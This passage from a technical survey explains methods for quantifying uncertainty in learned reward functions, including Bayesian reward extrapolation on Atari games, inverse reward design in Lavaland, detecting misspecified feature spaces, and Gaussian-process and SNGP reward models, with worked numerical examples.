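| Ordinary plants, rewards observed | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary plants, rewards hidden | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar plant (1,0,0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar plant (1,1,1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most cautious agent watered the plant with code (1,0,0) about a fifth as often as the agent with one network. Plain averaging accounts for 85% of that reduction, and using the worst of the ten networks instead of their average adds little. The extra caution also reduced the watering of ordinary plants by about 12% compared with plain averaging. The figure of 4.01 for one network is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. These results are counts of waterings, so they measure how cautious the agents were but not whether the caution was right.

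Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that a single network treats (1,0,0) as a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. A linear model would make a similar prediction. Given many ratings of plants at 1 and cacti at −1, it predicts a reward of 1.00 ± 0.58 for watering this plant, the same as for an ordinary plant but with considerable uncertainty.

### Bayesian reward extrapolation

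In most tasks nobody can supply a good feature list, so a network has to learn one. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) combines learned features with a posterior in a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation. Brown and Niekum applied it to five Atari games, which the agent had to learn from screen images with the score hidden.

The method starts with 12 mediocre plays of a game, ranked from worst to best. A network learns to predict the rankings. Brown and Niekum then freeze every layer except the last, so that the reward becomes w·φ, where φ is a set of 65 learned features and w is their weights, and sample the posterior over w. Each step changes w slightly at random, checks how well the new weights explain the rankings, and keeps or rejects the change accordingly. Since φ is fixed, this check takes only a few multiplications. They drew 100,000 samples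 on a laptop in about five minutes. With Ramachandran and Amir's original method, a single sample would need more than ten hours of training, because the sampler has to solve the game for each candidate reward.

Freezing the features also means that evaluating an agent takes little compute. The agent's expected return is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over a play, averaged across the agent's plays. The evaluator calculates Φ once and multiplies it by every sampled w. The 5th percentile of the results is a cautious estimate, since the posterior gives a 95% probability that the true return is higher.

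The learned rewards often extrapolated well. Agents trained on the posterior's mean reward beat the best demonstration in four of the five games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the best of the 12 demonstrations scored 32 points, while the agent averaged 392.5.

Brown and Niekum also evaluated a Breakout agent that does nothing. It never releases the ball, so the game continues for almost 100,000 steps until the emulator stops it. The table compares this agent with others.

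| Game | Agent | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Briefly trained on the true score | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the mean learned reward | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 6256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |
| Beam Rider | Trained longest on the true score | 20.7 | 9.6 | 2618.5 |
| Beam Rider | Trained on the mean learned reward | 97.4 | 61.2 | 878.7 |
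| Enduro | Briefly trained on the true score | −12.0 | −163.0 | 7.7 |
| Enduro | Trained on the most probable reward | 208.6 | −176.5 | 569.7 |

In Breakout, doing nothing has by far the highest mean predicted return. The average reward function in the posterior gives it about 0.06 per step, which adds up over 100,000 steps. But any error in the reward per step adds up in the same way, so the spread of predicted returns is very wide, and its 5th percentile is lower than for any other Breakout agent. Doing nothing pushes the summed features to more extreme values, and the spread grows with them, which gives a useful warning here.

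The same cautious estimate misranked agents in other games. In Beam Rider, it put an agent far ahead of one that scored three times as much. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent with the highest score had the lowest 5th percentile. The estimate similarly misranked agents in Seaquest. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had fitted the rankings too closely, and proposed more training tasks to make the features richer.

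Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, using a network that also had to reconstruct the screen, predict what would happen next, infer which action the player took and estimate the time between two images. These tasks encourage the network to keep information that the rankings don't need. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile now correctly ranked the agents trained on the true score and was −1557.1 for doing nothing. In Breakout, however, it was 1.0 for doing nothing and −370.2 for an agent that scored 401. In Seaquest, the posterior was confident but wrong about doing nothing, which had a high mean and a high 5th percentile but scored no points.

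### What freezing the features does to the uncertainty

A posterior over the last layer accounts for uncertainty about how to weight the learned features, but not about whether the network learned the right ones. For example, after the delivery robot with sensors for paving and street lights had made 100 trips on paved, lit streets, its prediction for a paved street without lights was 0.50 ± 0.71. If a network had merged the two sensors into one feature, their average, because they always agreed in training, the prediction would be 0.50 ± 0.05, a spread 14 times narrower. If the network had kept only the street lights, the prediction would be exactly 0 with no spread.

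For states with an unseen feature or a broken correlation, the case for trusting the features is good when a person has chosen features that distinguish those states from familiar ones. It is weaker when a network has learned the features, because training on rankings does not push the network to preserve a distinction that never affected a ranking. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are only as safe as the learned features, and they leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work. Developers now put similar Bayesian last layers on language-model reward models, which have the same limitation.

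A prediction can still be confidently wrong when a feature's value is farther from the training data, as on the delivery robot's fast trip, or when the features don't record a difference, as on its trip past the sleeping baby. More data can correct such an error if the features distinguish the new state. Brown and colleagues added two ranked plays to the Breakout data, one by the agent that did nothing and one by the high-scoring agent. The 5th percentiles changed to −13.5 for the first agent and 289.1 for the second, which is the correct order. In Seaquest, one ranked example of doing nothing was enough to correct the error.

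The robot that passes a sleeping baby can't learn from its owner's correction in the same way. Suppose that after 100 ordinary trips with an average rating of 1, the owner rates one trip past the baby −5. If the robot has a sensor for babies, its prediction for trips past the baby changes from 0.99 ± 1.00 to −2.02 ± 0.71, and its prediction for ordinary trips barely changes. Without the sensor, its prediction for every trip, including the next one past the baby, falls from 0.99 to 0.93, and the standard deviation remains 0.10.

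## The case for leaving room in the model for what the designer forgot

On another view, confident mistakes like the one about the sleeping baby are a fault of the model. The designer's set of candidate reward functions is almost certainly incomplete, so a machine should not assume that something is harmless because the designer left it out. It should also check whether any of its candidates explains what people do.

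### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies this idea to a reward function that a person wrote by hand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the proxy. The designer chose it because the robot behaved well with it in the training environment. The proxy is therefore evidence that this behaviour was good there, but not evidence about anything the training environment lacked. As a formula:

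P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number β stands for the designer's skill, as α did for the expert's in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For a linear reward, the true value of a route is w·Φ, where Φ is again the summed features. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the true weights:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·Φ) / Z(w)

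The normalizing constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·Φ′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where Φ′ is the feature vector of the behaviour that each proxy would have produced.

Suppose Alice, the engineer who forgot about lava, chooses between two proxies. One sends the robot along a dirt path of 10 steps, and the other sends it across 6 steps of grass. Each step has a penalty of 1. Alice chooses the first proxy. With β = 1, the probability of that choice is 0.88 if each step on grass truly has an extra penalty of 1, and 0.02 if it has none, so her choice is strong evidence that she dislikes grass.

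Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava has a coefficient of zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. Alice's choice is therefore equally probable whether a step on lava is worth +5 or −5, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. A robot that takes the proxy literally would instead treat the missing penalty as a weight of exactly 0.

The formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produced in training. This protects the robot from numbers that Alice never tested, but it also means that the robot would ignore a penalty for lava if she had thought of lava in advance and written one in without testing it.

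### Computing the normalizing constant

Without Z, the posterior would favour weights that give every route a high reward, because those weights also give a high reward to the route the proxy produced. Dividing by Z means that a set of weights gains probability only if it makes the proxy's route better than the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the features of every route then leaves the posterior unchanged.

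"Inverse Reward Design" uses two approximations of Z, because calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One approximation samples a limited number of proxies, plans a route with each and sums over the results. It worked better when the sum also included the route that w itself would produce.

The other approximation sums over all possible routes instead of all possible proxies, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then learns from that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. β is higher when the robot assumes the designer is more skilled.

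### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves towards a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell when it maximized the proxy as written and when it used either approximation and planned for the worst of the sampled rewards.

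In the simplest condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, which it never sees in training, and the experimenters draw the proxy reward at random. In the second condition, two sensors each report dirt, grass or target. They always agree in training, but in the test one reports lava as grass and the other reports it as the target. In both conditions, inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that entered lava. With the two sensors, the cautious robot headed for the target on which both agreed.

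A designer who forgot about lava probably wouldn't have built a lava detector, so the other two conditions are more realistic. In both, the robot observes 50 numbers in each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain. Alice wants the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one condition, she fits a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three terrains she has in mind. The robot still avoided lava, although no feature specifically indicated it. The average readings for three terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so many linear rewards give those terrains the same average values but give lava different ones.

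In the last condition, Alice trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigns her reward weights to the labels. Every robot did much worse, the literal robot because the classifier has to give each lava cell one of the three labels and a single false target is enough to attract the robot. If 5% of lava cells were labeled as targets, for example, a map with 20 lava cells would contain at least one false target 64% of the time.

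Inverse reward design had a different problem. It assumed a reward linear in the 50 numbers, but the behaviour it was fitted to depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The inference had to find weights that roughly reproduced the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were. Finding suitable weights was considerably easier when Alice's proxy was itself linear in the raw numbers.

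### A reward outside the set

The method can only assign probability to rewards in its set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it will not perform well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They suggest, for example, describing each terrain by its red, green and blue values.

In the pictures of Lavaland, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. If the colours are pure, yellow is red plus green, so in a linear model the reward for lava equals the reward for the target minus the reward for grass. With Alice's values, that is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. Every linear reward that is positive for the target and negative for grass must therefore be higher for lava than for the target, so planning for the worst candidate offers no protection.

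They also assume that the designer's errors are independent, and leave systematic errors to future work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) needs no model of the designer's choices and trains against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. But this too requires deciding in advance which rewards are plausible.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

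Inverse reward design fixes β in advance, but if a robot instead infers a similar number from what people do, that number can also test the model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) do this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* for a robot arm that people correct by pushing. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants it closer to the table.

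If she had really wanted a lower arm, though, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. Bobu and colleagues turn this into an estimate of β:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the actual push, k is the number of joints, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For an arm with seven joints and |u|² = 4, β is 7 if the smallest sufficient push has |u*|² = 3.5, and 1 if it has |u*|² = 0.5. A low value means that the known features explain the push poorly. The robot converts β into a probability p that the person was correcting something it knows about, and updates its weights by roughly

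new weights = old weights − α·p·(change in features)

The weights are costs, and α sets the step size. When p is near 1, the robot learns as usual, and when p is near 0, it keeps its old weights.

In their user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had no feature for the cup's angle, estimating β kept its path significantly closer to the intended one than a fixed β did. When it had the relevant feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also found that the robot made fewer unwanted changes with an estimated β. Without the angle feature, however, the robot only avoided learning something false about the table and still did not learn to hold the cup upright.

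In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint posterior over the weights and β. The weight vector must have length 1, because otherwise doubling it and halving β would give the same predictions. If some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on those weights at a high β. If none does, the posterior spreads almost evenly over the weights at the lowest values of β.

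Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

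### When a missing feature looks like noise

The test failed when Bobu and colleagues moved the starting position. Some of the people protecting their clothes now also steered clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. From the new position, distance from the laptop was correlated with distance from their clothes, so the robot could explain their behavior with a feature it had, even though they were acting on one it lacked.

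Skilled behaviour can also look unexplained. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration would drop the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy, and what they wanted was clear only from all 12 together.

A robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in human behaviour. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit, and expect it to happen more often as the set of candidates grows. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the noise from its data, and its 100 ordinary ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A single −5 for the trip past the baby then makes its predictions only about 15% less certain, and the extra uncertainty applies to every trip. The robot may need many more reactions before no mixture of noise and known features can explain them.

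The robot also can't test its candidates until someone pushes the arm or complains about the noise, so it gets no warning on its first trip past the baby. Designers can try to provoke such reactions earlier. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains a policy on a written proxy, has people compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and changes only the places where the proxy wrongly gave a high reward. This can expose a flaw during training if the policy reaches the bad states there and the people comparing the behaviour notice the problem.

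### When two sources disagree

Ignoring an unexplained correction leaves the robot with its old posterior, which may be narrow and wrong. A wider posterior would be safer. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study how to obtain one when two sources of evidence conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices will reach opposite conclusions, and at least one of them will assign high probability to a wrong answer.

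Multiplying the evidence from different sources can make overconfidence worse. Suppose one source puts the reward weight on cake at 3 and another puts it at 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a very wide prior, Bayes' rule combines them into an estimate of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is smaller than either source's. The standard deviation would still be 0.71 if the sources had put the weight at 300 and 0.

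Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose four properties for a distribution over rewards that combines two sources. It should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features. It should also include the trade-offs in between. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, it should remain possible that she prefers a flight of middling price and length. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Where they lead to different behaviours, the two behaviours should be about equally likely.

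Multitask inverse reward design simulates a set of demonstrations, some following the first reward and the rest following the second, and learns a reward from the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. Following any reward in that distribution is provably no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two sources. A variant draws its demonstrations from all feature-by-feature mixtures of the two rewards.

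| Property | Product of normal distributions | Multitask inverse reward design | Variant with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes feature-by-feature mixtures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Includes intermediate trade-offs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour on which the sources agree | No | Yes | Only if all mixtures agree |
| Balances conflicting behaviours | No | Yes | Yes |

The product of normal distributions gives the mixtures some probability only because a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. With weights of 300 and 0, both sources would lie more than 200 standard deviations from the combined estimate.

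No method can fully satisfy both the first and third properties. In a simulated kitchen, one source gives cake a reward of 3 and the other gives toast 3, while both give pasta 1. Cake and toast require dough, but pasta requires flour that hasn't been made into dough. Neither source would lead the robot to make pasta, so a distribution that preserves this agreement lets the robot turn the flour into dough. But if each source is wrong about the food it scores highest, pasta is the best choice, and a distribution that includes this possibility makes the robot keep the flour.

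The wider distribution is the better choice for a robot in unfamiliar states. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, rewards that produce identical behaviour in training may produce different behaviour in a new environment, so the distribution has to contain the true reward itself. The drawback is that the robot will more often leave the flour untouched. And if the true reward depends on something missing from the feature list, none of these distributions contains it.

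### Adding the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks a person to teach it a new feature when its confidence, β, falls below a threshold. The person does this by giving feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The feature's value should fall steadily along the trace, so every pair of states in it gives a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average in the paper's data, gives 741 comparisons.

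A small neural network uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn the feature from these comparisons. Extra comparisons train it to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, and learns the weight by returning to the correction it could not explain.

Bobu and colleagues tested the learned features on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Most features were close to the true ones, but a complicated one about passing between two objects was only roughly right. They also compared the method with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, the rewards built from traces were closer to the true reward regardless of the amount of data, and they improved with more data, while the other network's did not. The result held when 12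 people who were new to the method taught the features in a simulator and the competing network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

These participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which feature to teach. Someone who only feels uneasy about the robot may not know what to demonstrate. Like the frozen features in Bayesian reward extrapolation, the new feature has no uncertainty of its own.

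More recently, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people control the features they are paying attention to, so a feature that varies widely across demonstrations may be one they forgot or one they don't care about. The demonstrations alone don't show which, so the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about, such as distance from the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

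In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the explanation always named the right feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of diagnosis to correct the posterior and to direct people's attention when they compare behaviours.

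Both methods assume that the relevant feature is already on a list of candidates. Looking for high variation also misses features that change only in unfamiliar states, because they have no variation in the demonstrations. If the demonstration room contained no lava, for example, this test would not single out lava.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the designer to list every feature in advance. A person corrects the robot, for instance by telling it not to spill coffee on her laptop. A language model checks whether the existing features cover the correction and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. It then broadens features where possible, in this case from laptops to all electronics, and removes those it classifies as irrelevant.

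In seven simulated navigation tasks, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people who typed their own corrections for a simulated arm rated this method better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods.

Broadening a feature means the robot doesn't always have to wait for a reaction. After one complaint about a laptop, it can also keep coffee away from a phone that nobody has mentioned. This relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Removing features carries the opposite risk, because the robot has no uncertainty about a feature no longer on its list.

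## The case for uncertainty that grows with distance from the data

The delivery robot measures its speed, but its linear model can represent reward only as a straight line through zero. It therefore still predicts a reward of 4.95 ± 0.50 for the fast trip, which the owner would rate −5. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, removes this restriction. A designer can set it up so that predictions become less certain as a state gets farther from the ones people have rated.

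### The kernel and the posterior

Before any ratings, a Gaussian process gives the reward of every state a normal distribution, usually with mean 0. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the rewards of two states x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ determines how far a rating's influence extends. The correlation between two rewards is 0.61 when the states are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

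If each rating has noise with variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the reward of a new state x a normal distribution with

mean = kₓᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + I)⁻¹kₓ

where y is the list of ratings, K contains the kernel values between the rated states, and kₓ contains those between x and each rated state. The first term of the variance is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. As x moves away from the rated states, kₓ shrinks towards zero, so the mean and the variance both return to their prior values.

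The linear model is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel φ(x)·φ(x′). Under that kernel, the rewards at 1 and 5 metres per second have a correlation of exactly 1, so learning one also determines the other. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation falls with distance.

### The fast trip again

Suppose the robot keeps its 100 ratings at 1 metre per second, which average 1, but replaces the linear model with a squared-exponential kernel that has a prior variance of 1. The table shows its predictions for 5 metres per second. The last column shows the gain from letting the owner veto the trip, if the alternative is staying at home for a reward of 0.

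| Model | Correlation between the two speeds | After 100 ratings | After 10,000 ratings | Standard deviations from 100-rating prediction to −5 | Gain from a veto after 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length scale 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Length scale 5 | 0.73 | 0.72 ± 0.69 | 0.73 ± 0.69 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Length scale 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 ± 0.22 | 0.98 ± 0.20 | 27 | about 0 |
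| Linear | 1.00 | 4.95 ± 0.50 | 5.00 ± 0.05 | 20 | about 0 |

Another 9,900 ratings at the usual speed hardly reduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the reward at the other speed. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards at the two speeds, the standard deviation at the other speed can't fall below √(1 − ρ²), however many of these ratings the owner gives.

The mean prediction changes as well. A planner that maximizes expected reward and ignores the spread would choose the fast trip under the linear model, which predicts a reward of 4.95 for it and 0.99 for a trip at the usual speed. With any of the three length scales, the planner would keep to the usual speed. This protection depends on the prior mean. If the owner had rated ordinary trips −1 on average, predictions for unfamiliar speeds would rise towards the prior mean of 0, and the planner would prefer those speeds.

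Even with a length scale of 1, the true reward is five standard deviations from the prediction, because the data have almost no influence at that distance and the prior gives a reward of −5 almost no probability. With a prior standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the true reward would be 1.0, 1.7 and 6.0 standard deviations away for length scales of 1, 5 and 20. The robot's caution in unfamiliar states therefore depends on how bad the designer thought an outcome could be.

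Uncertainty that grows with distance from the data doesn't help when the features don't record a difference. The trip past the sleeping baby has the same features as an ordinary trip, so its distance from the data is zero, and the prediction is the same as the linear model's at every length scale.

### Choosing the length scale

Learners often estimate the length scale by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. This method can't work with the robot's data, because all 100 trips were at the same speed. Every entry of K is 1 whatever the length scale, so the ratings are exactly as probable with a length scale of 1 as with 20.

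More varied data can mislead the robot. Suppose the owner's true reward is again 1.5x − 0.5x² at speed x, which is 1 at both 1 and 2 metres per second. If she rates 50 trips at each speed and both groups average 1, the reward seems not to depend on speed. The ratings are then about 4.5 times as probable with a length scale of 20 as with a length scale of 1. With a length scale of 20, the robot predicts 0.98 ± 0.19 at 5 metres per second, but the true reward is −5, about 31 standard deviations away. The prediction relies on the reward varying as gently at high speeds as at low ones.

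A length scale can also be too short. After 100 trips at 1 metre per second, a robot with a length scale of 1 predicts 0.60 ± 0.80 at 2 metres per second, so it has reason to ask about a trip that the owner would like just as much as the usual one. With a length scale of 5, it would go ahead at 2 metres per second and still gain a little from asking at 5 metres per second. That is roughly what the owner wants, but 100 ratings at one speed give no reason to choose a length scale of 5 over any other.

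The units of the features also matter. If speed and grass share a length scale of 5, crossing grass moves the state by 1, the same distance as driving 1 metre per second faster. The Gaussian process then predicts 0.97 ± 0.22 for a trip across grass, while the linear model predicts 0.99 ± 1.00. A Gaussian process can thus give less uncertainty than a linear model for an unseen feature. The designer can solve this by giving each feature its own length scale, but must set the one for grass by hand, because the data can't determine it when no training trip crossed grass.

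### Gaussian processes in reward learning

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) applied this kind of model to learning from demonstrations. The method learns how relevant each feature is to the expert's behaviour. It treats the rewards at a limited set of points in feature space as unknowns, and Levine and colleagues found that the states in the demonstrations often work well as those points. It searches for the rewards and kernel parameters that best explain the expert's actions while remaining plausible under the Gaussian process. It then uses the posterior mean as the reward for every other state.

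That last step does not use the posterior variance. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* that the method sets the variance of the remaining rewards to zero to keep the calculation manageable. The method gains the flexibility of a Gaussian process but gives the planner no warning about unfamiliar states. Qiao and Beling (2012) similarly search for the single most probable reward function in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*.

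The method of Levine and colleagues assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. Jin and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. In their "binary world", each cell of a grid is red or blue. A cell is worth +1 if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The cell's features are the colours of those nine cells. Changing one of them from red to blue is the smallest possible step in feature space, but it can change the reward from +1 to −1.

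An ordinary Gaussian process performed satisfactorily in the world where it had demonstrations but much worse in a new one. Jin and colleagues' deep Gaussian process did significantly better in the new world. It first passes the features through another Gaussian process, which learns new features that place cells with the same reward close together. For new states, however, Jin and colleagues again used point estimates, because averaging over the full posterior took too much computation.

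An expert avoids bad states, so those are often the states farthest from the demonstration data. Lee, Choi and Oh address this gap with a Gaussian process that also learns from demonstrations of what not to do.

#### Teaching a robot mini-golf

Gaussian processes can also learn rewards from comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person secretly gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and had to learn the reward as a function of two features, the speed and angle of its shot. It showed people pairs of shots, and they said which they preferred.

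The robot used the posterior's uncertainty to choose its questions. For each possible pair, it calculated how uncertain it was about the person's answer and subtracted the part of that uncertainty due to noise in the person's choices. It then asked about the pair with the largest remainder. This rule favors questions that the person can answer easily but the robot can't predict.

Bıyık and colleagues compared three learners, training each on 15 questions per person and testing it on five more chosen at random. Each learner then made its best shot, which the person rated from 1 to 9.

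| Learner | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear learner did badly because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the range of possible shots, while many people's favourite target was in the middle. The Gaussian process could represent a peak there.

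This is good evidence that a Gaussian process can learn a curved reward from few answers. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar states, since the test shots came from the same range as the training shots. The robot also used its uncertainty only to choose questions, and its final shot was the one with the highest learned reward.

Comparisons can't determine where zero reward lies, so Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of an arbitrary reference point to 0. Their kernel also makes the posterior mean return to 0 far from the comparisons. On average, the robot therefore expects an unfamiliar shot to be as good as the reference shot, even if the reference shot is excellent.

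#### Using the spread to plan

The spread in predicted rewards makes a robot careful only if its planner uses that spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this in a small grid world where the demonstrations leave one tile's reward uncertain. The paper derives a posterior over rewards from a posterior over the expert's long-run values. It reports that, under the mean reward, crossing the tile is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so a planner that uses the mean crosses it. When the planner instead subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the planner goes around.

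Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use the spread in the opposite direction. They add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, so that a simulated robot arm explores unfamiliar behaviour while it learns from comparisons. They prove that the method's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the error in its long-run value estimates also grows slowly enough. The proof assumes that the rewards come from a well-calibrated Gaussian process, meaning that the true reward stays within a known number of standard deviations of the mean. For the delivery robot with a length scale of 20, that number would have to be at least 27. The proof also assumes that the true reward is smooth enough for the chosen kernel.

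In practice, Nabail and colleagues use ensembles (groups of networks trained on the same task), which they acknowledge may not match the Gaussian processes in the proof. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, their method averaged a 76.1% success rate over training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the uncertainty bonuses or the method for choosing comparisons. Removing only the bonus for reward uncertainty lowered the rate to 75.5%. The good results therefore provide little evidence that the reward uncertainty was accurate.

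### What counts as near in images and text

For the delivery robot, distance is a difference in speed. Images and text have no such obvious measure of distance. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but not what the photograph depicts, while adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out that a Gaussian process applied directly to such inputs tends to generalize poorly. Researchers therefore often apply it to the features a neural network computes. This makes it vulnerable to feature collapse, in which the network gives different inputs nearly the same features.

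For example, if the network has kept only the information about street lights, a lit track across a muddy field is at distance zero from a paved, lit street, so the Gaussian process gives both the same low uncertainty.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for making a classifier's uncertainty depend on distance from its training data. Some inputs may come from outside the training domain, where the correct labels could be anything. For several standard measures of error, the worst-case error is smallest when the model's predictions are used inside the domain and every class is given equal probability outside it. This requires the model to have some measure of how far an input is from its training data.

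This rule is deliberately pessimistic. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues note that it treats every new input as the worst case, although new kinds of input are often related to familiar ones, as a pickup truck is to a truck. The same objection applies to a reward that returns to its prior on every new path.

### Spectral normalization and the Gaussian process layer

Liu and colleagues' Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) makes two changes to an ordinary network. It applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers, which limits how much they can distort distances, and it replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

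The first change relies on a common design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, so that its output is x + g(x). Suppose that moving the input by some distance never moves the correction g by more than α times that distance, with α below 1. The block then can't shrink a distance by more than a factor of 1 − α or stretch it by more than a factor of 1 + α. For a network of m blocks, the limits are

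(1 − α)ᵐ × distance before ≤ distance after ≤ (1 + α)ᵐ × distance before

The algorithm enforces this after every training step. It estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and, if that factor exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the whole matrix down to meet the limit.

The guarantee can be weak. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, a distance can still shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of about 58. With α = 0.1, it can shrink by a factor of at most 2.9, but each block can then change its input only slightly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can't preserve distances exactly when it compresses its input into fewer numbers, and that very strict limits make it harder for the network to learn, so they recommend tuning the limit.

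The second change takes the network's features h and computes a longer list of random ones:

Φ = √(2/D) cos(−Wh + b)

The entries of W and b are random numbers that stay fixed during training, and D is the number of random features, 1,024 in the experiments. The output is β·Φ, where β is a list of weights that the network learns. For two inputs, the product Φ·Φ′ is approximately exp(−|h − h′|²/2), the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. The layer is therefore a linear model that behaves approximately like a Gaussian process, and its variance has the familiar form

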